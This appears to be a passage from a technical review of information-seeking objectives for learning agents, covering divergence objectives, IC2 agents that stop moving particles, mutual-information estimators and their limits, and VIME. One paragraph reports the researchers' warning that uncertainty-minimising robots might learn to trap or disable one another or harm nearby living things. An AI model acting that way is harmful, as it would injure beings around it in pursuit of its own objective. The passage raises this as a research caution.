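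The kind of exploration depends on what S includes. If S is a hidden state or the parameters of a model, the future half is ordinary information gain. If S is the agent's own future actions, that half becomes a form of empowerment. If S is a choice among skills, the agent learns skills that an observer could tell apart by their results. Actions and skills have no past half because the agent already knows which ones it chose.

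This works only if the target links observations to internal states. If τ treats them as independent, then τ(s|o) is just τ(s), and the information bound cannot exceed zero. According to Hafner and colleagues, this is why a popular family of reinforcement learning methods that rewards agents for keeping their actions random doesn't make them seek information.

### Wanting the best outcome, or the whole distribution

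Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, asked more generally which objectives produce an information term. They describe an agent's goals by a distribution p*(o) over observations, as active inference does, and distinguish two ways of pursuing them. An agent with an evidence objective maximises the expected log-probability of what it will observe:

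Σ p(o|a) log p*(o).

An agent with a divergence objective tries to reproduce the whole desired distribution, by minimising KL( p(o|a) ‖ p*(o) ).

Expanding the KL divergence shows how the two are related:

−KL( p(o|a) ‖ p*(o) ) = Σ p(o|a) log p*(o) + H(O).

The divergence objective is therefore the evidence objective plus a reward for varied observations. The first section showed that H(O) is I(S;O) + H(O|S), so

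−KL( p(o|a) ‖ p*(o) ) = evidence + information gain + irreducible noise.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that information-seeking comes from trying to match a distribution, and that maximising expected reward can't produce it. The algebra supports the first claim, but the agent receives the same credit for a bit of noise as for a bit of information.

To illustrate the difference, they chose a desired distribution with two humps, centred on 1 and 4, and adjusted a two-humped prediction to suit each objective. Maximising evidence concentrated the entire prediction in a spike at the most desired value, whereas minimising divergence reproduced both humps almost exactly.

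They also argue that an evidence objective requires the agent to minimise information gain. That claim is too strong. Evidence can be written as −KL − H(O), but the entropy term does not penalise varied observations overall, because −KL contains +H(O) and the two cancel. If an agent wants two outcomes equally, a coin toss between them gives it the same evidence as getting either one for certain. Such an agent has no reason to seek or avoid information for its own sake. It will still gather information that helps it reach a better outcome if it plans ahead, like the reward-maximising mouse in the T-shaped maze.

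Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching a distribution could explain probability matching, a well-known oddity in human choices. When one option pays 90% of the time and another pays 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option on about 10% of trials, though they would earn more by always choosing the better one. Whether a divergence objective predicts this depends on the target distribution. Suppose the agent observes only whether it was paid. If the target is payment on 82% of trials, the agent will choose the better option 90% of the time, because that yields payment at exactly this rate. If the target is 90% or more, it will always choose the better option.

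### What keeps the agent away from noise?

In the choice between the valve sensor and the box that emits 8 random binary digits, the agent could see 258 different readings, two from the sensor and 256 from the box. If the agent's posterior is accurate, the information bound is exact. Millidge and colleagues show that in this case the divergence over observations and internal states together, which Hafner and colleagues minimise, equals the divergence over observations alone, so the same figures apply to both frameworks.

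The table compares two targets. One gives all 258 readings the same probability. The other gives each instrument half the total probability and divides that half among its readings in proportion to how often they actually occur.

| Target | Action | Preference term | Information | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings equally likely | Read the sensor | 7.54 | 0.21 | 7.33 |
| All readings equally likely | Read the box | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
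| Half for each instrument | Read the sensor | 1.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Half for each instrument | Read the box | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the first target, the agent reads the box. With the second, the actions tie, because the sensor's preference term is worse by exactly the 0.21 bits it gains in information. (The agent could do better still by tossing a coin to choose which instrument to read, because that would match the target perfectly.) So having an information term doesn't mean the agent prefers informative observations. The information term determines the choice only between actions with equal preference terms, and the preference term itself rewards noise.

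Hafner and colleagues expect their agent to avoid inputs that its model can't predict, because the target gives such inputs a low probability. Each string from the box does have a low probability, only 1/512 under the second target, but there are 256 strings, and the reward for variety makes up for this. To keep the agent away, the target has to give the box as a whole very little weight. In both frameworks, the protection against noise comes from the choice of target. Expected free energy removes the noise with a separate term, the penalty for ambiguity.

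The framework handles noise in memory better. An agent that copies the random digits into its memory still gains 8 bits of information, but the copying also moves the contents of memory 8 bits away from what the target predicted before the reading, so the net gain is zero.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) applies a similar approach to active inference. It replaces expected free energy with a divergence that the agent minimises under constraints. This divergence coincides with variational free energy for perception and differs from expected free energy by an entropy term for action. Much of the disagreement between these proposals is about which entropies to reward.

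Subtracting observation noise does not remove randomness in the state itself. Suppose S is the current position of a particle that moves at random. Even if the agent sees the particle perfectly, its next position is uncertain, so each observation gives new information about S. None of this information is noise as measured by H(O|S), because the position fully determines the observation. An agent that seeks information about the current state can therefore watch the particle forever, while one that seeks information about the rules of its motion will eventually lose interest.

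### Stopping the world instead of watching it

An agent can also deal with a moving particle by stopping it. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built agents around this idea in *Information is Power*. In their example, a goat wanders out of view, so the agent no longer knows where it is. The agent could keep following the goat or build a fence.

The internal state S is now a learned representation of the world, and the agent updates its belief about S at every step from camera images. Averaging these beliefs over an episode gives what Rhinehart and colleagues call the latent visitation, which records how much probability each state received over the whole period. Their stated objective is to minimise its entropy. If q_t is the belief at step t and v is the average of these beliefs, then

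H(v) = average of H(q_t) + average of KL( q_t ‖ v ).

The first average is the agent's uncertainty at each moment, which it can lower by observing. The second measures how much the agent's beliefs change over time, which it can lower by keeping the world from changing.

Suppose a ball is in one of two cells. If the ball is at rest and the agent doesn't know which cell it is in, looking lowers the entropy from 1 bit to nearly zero. If the ball keeps switching cells, looking removes the agent's uncertainty at each moment, but the ball still spends half its time in each cell, so the visitation entropy stays at 1 bit unless the agent stops the ball.

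Rhinehart and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments, without giving the agents any reward for a task:

- **Small rooms.** The agent moves on a grid of 5 × 5 cells divided into an empty room and a room with two moving particles. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and can "tag" a particle to stop it.
- **Large rooms.** The same task has a grid of 15 × 15 cells, five particles and a 5 × 5 view.
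- **Box.** In a three-dimensional room, the agent can freeze a bouncing box or trap it against a wall.
- **Monsters.** In a scenario from the video game *Doom*, the agent stands in the middle of an arena, turns, and shoots approaching monsters.

Their main agent, IC2, received −KL( q_t ‖ v ) as its reward, with v averaged over the episode so far. A "niche creation" agent received −KL( q_t ‖ v ) − H(q_t), which corresponds more closely to the stated objective. Other agents received rewards for certainty (low H(q_t)), for information gain about the current state, or for both niche creation and information gain. The outside baselines were SMiRL, which minimises the surprise of observations, and an agent that maximises empowerment. Rhinehart and colleagues also included random actions and an expert with access to the true state or the game's reward. They trained each method three times and averaged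 the results over 150 episodes:

| Agent | Particles stopped, small rooms | Particles stopped, large rooms | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
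| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The information-gain agent behaved as the formula predicts. In the small rooms, it kept 55% of the particles in view on average and stopped none of them. In the *Doom* arena, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the camera on the monster, because its random movements constantly supplied new information. SMiRL often hid in the empty room, where nothing surprising could enter its view.

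The results also show that gaining information and becoming certain can be different goals. For the valve, they are the same on average, because looking doesn't affect the valve. When actions affect S, an agent can gain more information by first letting S become uncertain. In the small rooms, the certainty agent had only 1% of the particles in view, far fewer than the information-gain agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the box environment, where the agent with the combined reward tended to trap the box without freezing it, so the box could still rattle against the wall and provide information.

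IC2's results show that an agent can learn to control its surroundings without a task reward, but they are weaker evidence for the stated objective. The niche creation agent, whose reward matched that objective most closely, did worse than random actions in all four environments. IC2's reward leaves out the penalty for uncertainty, which Rhinehart and colleagues say encourages exploration. Under this reward, an agent whose beliefs stayed equally vague throughout would score as well as one that had found and stopped every particle, so the reward alone doesn't explain why IC2 looked for them. Adding information gain to niche creation gave the best results for the box and the large rooms, but that agent killed no monsters.

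Training IC2 also uses information gain. An agent whose model doesn't include the particles has no reason to stop them, and could satisfy its objective by standing still. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate agent to seek information about the model's parameters, and used its experience to improve the model.

They also warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. For the same reason, an agent without safeguards might learn to trap or destroy living things around it.

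## Tests of how well mutual information can be computed

An infotaxis searcher can compute its objective exactly, but Rhinehart and colleagues' agents receive camera images. There are too many possible images to list, so these agents have to estimate the objective. If an agent has an observation model (a formula for p(o|s)), the main obstacle is computing time. If it has only a record of paired states and observations, there is also a limit on what any method can guarantee.

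### An average inside a logarithm

With an observation model, mutual information is the average of log p(o|s) − log p(o) over the states and observations the agent expects. The model supplies the first logarithm directly. The second is harder, because p(o) is itself an average of p(o|s) over all possible states. An agent with too many states to add up can sample some of them instead. Statisticians call an estimate from random samples a Monte Carlo estimate, and because this one sits inside another, the method's name is nested Monte Carlo:

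1. Draw a state s from the prior, then simulate an observation o from p(o|s).
2. Draw M more states from the prior, ignoring s and o.
3. Average the probability of o over those M states, as an estimate of p(o).
4. Record log p(o|s) minus the logarithm of that average.
5. Do all this N times and average the recorded numbers.

Step 3 estimates p(o) correctly on average, but the final answer is too high on average. Suppose p(o) is 0.5, and step 3 gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The base-2 logarithms of these estimates are −2 and −0.42, which average −1.21, while the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. The average is too low because a logarithm falls faster below any point than it rises above it. Step 4 subtracts this logarithm, so the final answer is too high.

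The valve sensor from the first section is worth 0.211 bits. Here is what the method gives for it on average, next to a variant that the next part explains:

| States drawn in step 2 | Nested Monte Carlo | Same, with s included in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.214 | 0.208 |

Raising N reduces the estimate's random error but not this bias, so the estimate settles on the wrong number. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that for smooth functions the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/M². The best way to divide a total of T = N × M draws is to make M proportional to the square root of N. The typical error then falls as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) for an ordinary average, so making the error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many draws rather than 100. One more level of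 nesting, which can arise when an agent simulates other agents' reasoning, raises that to 10,000.

Rainforth and colleagues also found that if only a few observations are possible, the agent can estimate each p(o) once and reuse it, which restores the ordinary rate. This works for the valve sensor, which has just two readings, but not for a camera. *Approximation of differential entropy in Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2025) still describes the computation required by standard nested estimators as typically prohibitive.

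The method is least reliable when an observation is likely in only a few states. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) also raises this difficulty. Suppose a second instrument shows the valve's true position 40% of the time and is otherwise blank. It provides 0.19 bits on average, slightly less than the sensor. With M = 10, about 4% of simulated readings are "shut", and in about a third of those cases the valve is open in all ten extra states. The estimate of p(o) is then zero, so its negative logarithm is infinite. One such case among the N repetitions makes the whole estimate infinite, and the agent picks the less informative instrument.

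### Cheaper bounds

*A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) fixes this by including the original state s in the average in step 3. Since s produced the observation, the observation tends to have a high probability under s. The average is now too high and the estimate too low, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The true value lies between the estimates from the two versions, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* uses a similar pair. The new estimate also can't be infinite. Because p(o|s) is one of the M + 1 terms in the average, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most M + 1, so the estimate is at most log(M + 1), or 6.7 bits with 100 extra states.

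Foster and colleagues can avoid this ceiling by drawing the extra states from a neural network's approximation to the posterior and weighting them to correct for the change. If the network matches the posterior exactly, the estimate is exact for any number of states. A lower bound also helps when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as the angle of a camera. Improving the network and choosing a better action both raise the bound, so one program can adjust them together. With an upper bound, the program would have to lower the bound to improve the network and raise it to improve the action.

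Nested Monte Carlo is also slow because it estimates p(o) from scratch for every simulated observation. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) instead fits one function for all of them. Fitting the posterior gives the Barber and Agakov lower bound from the previous section, while fitting p(o) gives an upper bound. The paper recommends approximating whichever variable has fewer dimensions. Both methods converge at the ordinary rate if the family of functions contains the right one. Otherwise they converge quickly to a wrong answer, though a hybrid with nested Monte Carlo can remove this error with more computation.

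### Estimating from samples alone

If the agent has pairs of states and observations but no formula for p(o|s), it can shuffle the observations among the states to make pairs in which S and O are independent. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the true pairs' distribution, p, from the shuffled pairs' distribution, q. Many estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to give a high score f(s,o) to true pairs and a low score to shuffled ones.

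The Donsker–Varadhan bound turns any such score into a lower bound:

I(S;O) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − log(average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

To see why, let r be the distribution q multiplied by e^f and rescaled to sum to one. The right-hand side is then Σ p log(r/q), which equals KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r). KL(p‖q) is the mutual information, and KL(p‖r) can't be negative. The two sides are equal when f is log(p/q), because r then equals p. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains its critic to maximize the right-hand side.

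The proof requires exact averages, but MINE estimates them from samples. As in nested Monte Carlo, the logarithm of a sampled average is biased downward. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* points out that MINE's estimates are therefore neither lower nor upper bounds.

The error can be infinite. Suppose S is a random string of 20 binary digits and O is a perfect copy, so they share 20 bits. For the ideal critic, e^f is 2²⁰ when the strings match and 0 when they don't. On average, one shuffled pair in 2²⁰ matches, so the true average of e^f is 1 and its logarithm is 0. But a batch of 128 shuffled pairs has about one chance in 8,000 of containing a match. Without a match, the batch average is 0 and the estimate is infinite.

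An alternative named NWJ, after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a straight line that never lies below it. This removes the bias from sampling but not the dependence on rare pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the ideal critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true value in nats. MINE has the same problem for large n. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits how far any one shuffled pair can move the average, which lowers the variance but introduces a bias.

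InfoNCE uses a matching test instead. It takes a batch of K true pairs and compares each observation's score with its own state against its scores with all K states:

estimate = average over i of log [ e^f(sᵢ,oᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(sⱼ,oᵢ) ) ].

The numerator is also one of the K terms summed in the denominator, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log K. Foster and colleagues' bound has the same ceiling. The simplest form of that bound is InfoNCE with the known log p(o|s) as its critic. The ceiling keeps the variance low but causes a large bias when the true value is high.

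The estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | Either direction | Can grow exponentially with the true value |
| NWJ | Too low unless the critic is ideal | At least (e^I − 1)/n with the ideal critic |
| SMILE | Either direction; often too high for large values | Lower than MINE's |
| InfoNCE | Too low, severely so above log K | Low |

### The Gaussian test

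Researchers usually test these estimators on normally distributed variables, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. If S and O each have d independent components, and each component of S has correlation ρ with its partner in O, their mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²) nats. For twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.9, this is 16.6 nats.

With a batch of 128, InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats. Raising that limit to the true mutual information of 16.6 nats would take a batch of about 16 million, and InfoNCE would have to score every state in the batch against every observation. By Song and Ermon's formula, NWJ with a batch of 128 and the ideal critic has a standard deviation of at least 357 nats, more than 20 times the true value.

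McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, ran the test with 128 pairs of components. They trained each estimator on 3,000 batches of 128 samples and got these results in nats:

| Correlation | True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
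| 0.5 | 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 0.9 | 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The "MINE" column uses a refined training method for the same bound, and the last column is McAllester and Stratos's own estimator, described later. These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the true answer, which a real user wouldn't know. They also warn that Donsker–Varadhan, MINE and NWJ were highly unstable and often gave useless numbers.

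Song and Ermon tested estimators on images, for which no formula gives the mutual information, so they checked three properties instead. An estimate should be zero for unrelated images, should not rise when part of an image is deleted, and should double for two independent pairs of images. None of the estimators they tried passed every test. Those with critics did badly on the doubling test when the mutual information was high, so an agent using one could undervalue a second, independent source of information.

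### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Estimators do better when a few hidden factors account for all the dependence. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated two sets of 500 variables that shared 4 bits of information through ten underlying factors. Their procedure came close to the true value with only 256 samples. When they spread the same 4 bits across 100 or 500 factors, even about 100,000 samples weren't enough, because each factor carried too weak a signal. When the true value was 8 bits and the batch size was 128, InfoNCE levelled off at its 7-bit ceiling, while SMILE rose well above the true value as the number of samples increased. A version of SMILE that adds random noise to the network's internal summaries and penalises summaries that are too detailed stayed accurate.

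Their procedure also includes a check for failure. It repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and checks whether the results lie on a straight line. If they do, it extends the line to an infinite amount of data and gives a margin of error. Otherwise it gives no estimate. For noisy pictures of handwritten digits that shared only the digit's identity, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

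Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared a wider range of methods and found that none was best overall. On data with few dimensions, the best were older methods that needed little computation and used the distances between neighbouring samples. These methods were too slow to finish on raw images, but one of them was almost perfect once a neural network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. Estimators with critics also improved greatly when the images were compressed first.

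MINDE-C performed best when mutual information was high and the variables had many dimensions. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The model removes noise from one variable with and without the other as input, and MINDE-C estimates the mutual information from the difference between the results. With 64 Gaussian pairs sharing 128 nats, it recovered about 100. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each variable to have a uniform distribution, the estimate fell to 50, even though reversible rescaling can't change the mutual information.

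They also point out that some failures have little to do with the choice of estimator. When two Gaussian variables are almost perfectly correlated, a tiny error in the correlation causes a large error in the mutual information. At a correlation of 0.999999, about as close to 1 as their calculations could resolve, a single pair has only 6.56 nats of mutual information, near the level where their estimates stopped rising.

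New versions of the older bounds continue to appear. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE so that, for large batches, it can move smoothly between the Donsker–Varadhan bound and the looser NWJ bound.

### A limit on any guaranteed lower bound

Could a better estimator guarantee that two variables share at least 100 nats? McAllester and Stratos prove that it would need an impossible amount of data. Consider any method that turns N samples into a number, with a guarantee that for every possible distribution this number is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. They show that if N is at least 50, then whatever the samples come from, the number will be at most

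2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. For a million samples this is about 33 nats. A guarantee of 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

A simpler theorem of theirs, about KL divergence, shows how rare events cause the problem. Suppose the method is given a distribution p exactly but only N samples from another distribution, q, and must return a guaranteed lower bound on KL(p‖q). Now suppose the samples came instead from a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the divergence of p from the mixture is at most ln N.

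With probability at least 1/4, none of the N samples from the mixture come from the rare component, so they look exactly like samples from q. If the method reported more than ln N on over 4% of sets of N samples from q, it would do the same on over 1% of sets from the mixture, where any such answer is wrong, and so break its guarantee. The method must therefore report at most ln N on almost all sets from q, even when there is no rare component and the true divergence is enormous.

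McAllester and Stratos admit that this set-up is awkward for mutual information, because anyone who knows the distribution of true pairs could normally work out the distribution of shuffled ones. They prove the main theorem through entropy instead. A discrete variable's mutual information with another variable can't exceed its entropy, so any guarantee that the mutual information is high also guarantees that the entropy is high.

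Suppose N samples of S are all different, where N is a million. S might have infinitely many values, but the samples would also be consistent with only a few dozen times N² equally likely values, because repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of values, as in the birthday problem. In that second case, the entropy of S is only 2 ln N plus a small constant. The proof constructs such an alternative for any distribution by keeping its most common values and replacing the rest with a limited number of equally likely ones. The same limit applies to continuous variables, because sorting their values into fine enough bins preserves nearly all of their mutual information.

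MINE's original paper had claimed accurate, high-confidence estimates from far fewer samples. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in its proof.

The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold for every distribution. A researcher who knows the data are Gaussian can calculate mutual information from the correlations, and an agent with an observation model has a formula that the theorem doesn't assume is available. A method can also give an accurate estimate without a guarantee.

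### A difference of two entropies

McAllester and Stratos's own estimator takes this last option. It fits one model q(s) to the states alone and another, q(s|o), to the states given the observations, and then subtracts:

estimate = average of log(1/q(s)) − average of log(1/q(s|o)).

A wrong model gives the data a lower log probability, on average, than the true distribution would, so each average tends to overestimate its entropy. The difference between them can therefore be too high or too low, which means it isn't a bound. If the agent knows its own prior, only the second average needs a model, and the result is the Barber and Agakov bound.

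The estimator works for large values because neither average depends on extremely rare pairs. As long as the model never gives an outcome too small a probability, the sampling error in each average shrinks as 1/√N. In the Gaussian test, the estimator gave 104.18 nats from 384,000 samples, whereas a guaranteed bound from that many samples could hardly exceed 31. It had the advantage of correctly assuming normal distributions, but it did just as well when McAllester and Stratos had it assume a different family of distributions.

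On real text, the estimator gave 55 bits of mutual information between English sentences and their German translations, and 120 bits between related news articles. For randomly matched pairs, which should share no information, it gave about −2.5 bits. Nobody can verify the larger figures, because a better language model might predict the text more accurately than these models did. McAllester and Stratos remark that proving a lower bound on the entropy of text would amount to proving that no superintelligent model could predict it better.

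### Choosing between actions

An agent only needs to know which action has the highest mutual information, not the exact value. Song and Ermon note that an estimator would still be useful if it were always wrong by the same factor. Nested Monte Carlo's bias is also harmless if it is the same for every action, but the example of the two instruments shows that it may differ between actions.

A ceiling on the estimate causes a different problem. Suppose one action reveals a 10-digit binary code and another reveals a 20-digit one. With an ideal critic and a batch of 128, InfoNCE estimates about 6.9 bits for the first and 7.0 for the second. The real difference is 10 bits, but the estimated difference is so small that minor training errors may determine which action the agent takes. The agent can still tell a 1-bit action from a 3-bit one, so the ceiling matters most when several actions are very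 informative and the agent can take only one of them.

Estimators without a ceiling can mislead the agent in other ways. When their variance is high, the agent favours whichever action gets a high estimate by chance. Their estimates can also depend on how the data are presented. An agent that used MINDE-C to compare Foresti and colleagues' two sets of 64 pairs would rate one as twice as informative as the other, although both have 128 nats of mutual information.

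The ceiling can also affect what the agent's internal state represents. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) argue that a network trained on such a bound stops learning too early. In a video of many moving objects, tracking a few of them may be enough to pick out the true next frame from a batch, so training does little to make the network represent the others. They replaced the KL divergence with a distance that also measures how different the frames are, and their networks captured more of the scene. But this distance isn't mutual information, so it doesn't equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

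### Rewarding correct guesses

In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020), the agent guesses the unknown variable after each observation and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It therefore never has to estimate information or calculate a probability distribution over the answers.

The reward is related to entropy in a simple way. For a variable with two values, plot minus the entropy against the probability of the first value. The curve is U-shaped, highest at the two ends, where the agent is certain. The expected reward for always guessing the same value is a straight line on this plot, and subtracting a constant makes it a tangent that touches the curve from below. An agent that guesses the likelier value follows whichever tangent is higher. With n possible values, the gap between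 the curve and the tangents is exactly

ln(e + n − 1) − H − (probability of the likeliest value),

where H is the agent's remaining entropy in nats. The gap is never more than ln(e + n − 1) − 1. For two values this is 0.31 nats. For 50 values it is 2.95, out of a maximum entropy of 3.91, so the guarantee becomes weak when there are many possible answers.

Even a small gap can hide the full value of an observation. The agent in the valve example starts out 90% sure that the valve is open, so it guesses "open" and expects a reward of 0.9. If it reads the sensor first, it will be right 98.8% of the time after "open" and 50% of the time after "shut", so its expected reward is still 0.9. The sensor provides 0.21 bits of information, but an agent rewarded only for guessing correctly has no reason to prefer it to the box of random digits.

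Satsangi and colleagues remedy this by offering the agent more kinds of guess, each of which adds another tangent. For example, the agent could decline to guess and receive a fixed reward, which is 0.62 for two values. It would then decline after "shut", and reading the sensor would raise its expected reward from 0.9 to 0.92. The sensor now scores higher than the box, though its gain in expected reward is only about a seventh of the true information gain. With enough tangents, the agent can approximate the entropy to any accuracy. In the limit, it announces a full set of probabilities and receives the logarithmic score that Bernardo used to justify Lindley's measure.

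Satsangi and colleagues implemented the idea with two neural networks. One chooses where to look and earns a reward when the other guesses correctly. They tested the pair on recordings from a shopping mall, where the agent could consult one of ten cameras at each step and had to identify which of 2,500 cells a shopper was in. It did better than choosing cameras at random and better than an agent trained only to keep the shopper in view. A conventional method that represented the agent's beliefs with 1,500 samples earned less than half as much reward.

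In a second test, the networks uncovered small patches of a handwritten digit, one at a time, and guessed the digit after each patch. On average, more than 10 of their 12 guesses were right, so one or two patches were usually enough to identify the digit. They also learned faster with a reward for every guess than with a single reward at the end.

The method works only if its guesses can be checked against the correct answers during training. The mall recordings included each shopper's true position, but an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment usually doesn't have the correct answers.

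## Neural-network agents rewarded for information gain

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can train a neural network to predict the results of its actions. The predictions depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most of the work below, these weights are the internal state. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, so an agent that seeks information about the weights roughly resembles KL-KSA but is computable.

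### Choosing data for a network

The idea began as a way to choose training data. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) set out ways to calculate how much information a candidate measurement is expected to provide. The amount depends on what the information is about, and MacKay derived three criteria, each for a different target. All three assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, which MacKay warned might be their main weakness.

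Fitting a straight line shows what can go wrong. Suppose a learner can measure a quantity y at any point x between −1 and 1, and each measurement has normally distributed noise of variance σ². The learner believes that y depends on x in a straight line. Write v(x) for the variance of its belief about the line's height at x. Before the measurement, the reading has variance v(x) + σ². If the learner knew the line, it would be σ². The difference between the two entropies is the expected information gain:

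½ ln(1 + v(x)/σ²).

When the learner fits a straight line, v(x) is always largest at one end of the range, so the learner only measures at the ends. Suppose the true relationship is the curve y = x². Both ends have a height of 1, and the learner becomes certain that the line is flat. The true height in the middle is 0, but the learner never finds this out because, under its model, a measurement there is always less informative than one at an end.

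A neural network can represent curves, so it would avoid this mistake. It still depends on assumptions about noise and the form of the agent's uncertainty, and these assumptions cause problems later.

### VIME: a reward for changing the weights

In *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to agents that control simulated robots. They wanted agents to explore when rewards are rare, but simpler methods such as counting visits to each state don't work well for robots. One walking task in their tests needs 26 numbers to describe a state and an action. Even if each number is rounded to one of ten values, a table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

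VIME's objective is the mutual information between the next state and the weights, given the agent's history and its action. Computing the exact posterior over the weights is out of the question, so VIME gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. The agent then works as follows:

1. It takes an action, observes the next state and stores the transition in a pool of recent experience.
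2. It calculates how its distribution over the weights would change if it updated on that one transition.
3. It measures the change as a KL divergence from the old distribution to the new, and divides this by a typical value from recent trajectories.
4. It multiplies the result by a constant η and adds it to the task's reward.
5. After each batch of experience, it trains the network on random transitions from the pool, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the combined reward.

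The agent uses the update in step 2 only to calculate the bonus. The lasting update comes in step 5.

To save time, step 2 takes a single approximate step. Take a weight whose distribution has standard deviation σ, and let g be the slope of the transition's log probability with respect to that weight. The step moves the weight's mean by σ²g, and a shift of that size in a normal distribution has a KL divergence of

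(σ²g)² / (2σ²) = ½σ²g²,

apart from a constant for the step size. The bonus is therefore large when the agent is unsure of a weight and the transition gives it a strong reason to change that weight. The slope g grows with the prediction error, so VIME does reward error, but only in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. As evidence accumulates, σ should shrink and the bonus with it.

This bonus is a realised information gain, so the agent can compute it only after acting. Its average equals the mutual information if next states occur as often as the agent's beliefs predict. In practice the environment determines the next states, and Aubret and colleagues point out that papers on the subject often don't distinguish the average over actual next states from the average over predicted ones.

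Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three tasks that rewarded only success: getting an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car), swinging a pole upright, and making a simulated cheetah run five units forward. They ran each method ten times. Agents that explored by randomly varying their controls almost never reached the goal. Agents with a bonus for prediction error also did badly, while VIME reached the goal in most cases.

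In a harder task, a swimming robot with two links had to collect apples and avoid bombs. It first had to learn to swim, and VIME led it to coordinated movement even though swimming earned no reward. Exploration was unnecessary in the basic task of balancing a pole on a cart, where following the reward was enough. In Mountain Car, a wide range of η values worked, though a very high η made the agent explore at the expense of its task and a very low one had no effect.

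Treating the weights as independent is a crude approximation. If a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, the data may determine the sum but leave each weight uncertain, and independent distributions can't represent that. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced them with a distribution that allows weights to be correlated, and exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks in the comparison. The rest of the agent stayed the same, so the better estimate of uncertainty probably caused the improvement.

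VIME's networks were small, with one hidden layer of 32 units or two of 64. In 2022, Aubret and colleagues wrote that researchers had still shown VIME's value only in simple environments, and that its bonus could require a lot of computation.

### Disagreement between networks

A planner needs to score an action before taking it, which VIME can't do. The form H(O) − H(O|S) helps, because it involves only predictions of the next state. An agent can approximate it with an ensemble, a handful of networks that it trains separately and treats as equally likely:

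expected information gain ≈ H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction).

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. If one network predicts that pulling KL-KSA's lever will light the lamp 90% of the time and another predicts 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits, the same as the gain KL-KSA expected. If both networks predicted 50%, the lamp would be just as unpredictable, but the divergence would be zero.

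With M networks, this approximation can't give an estimate above log M, so five networks give at most 2.3 bits, however much the agent has to learn. Networks with the same design may also make the same wrong prediction about a place that none of them has seen, in which case the agent gets no information reward for going there.

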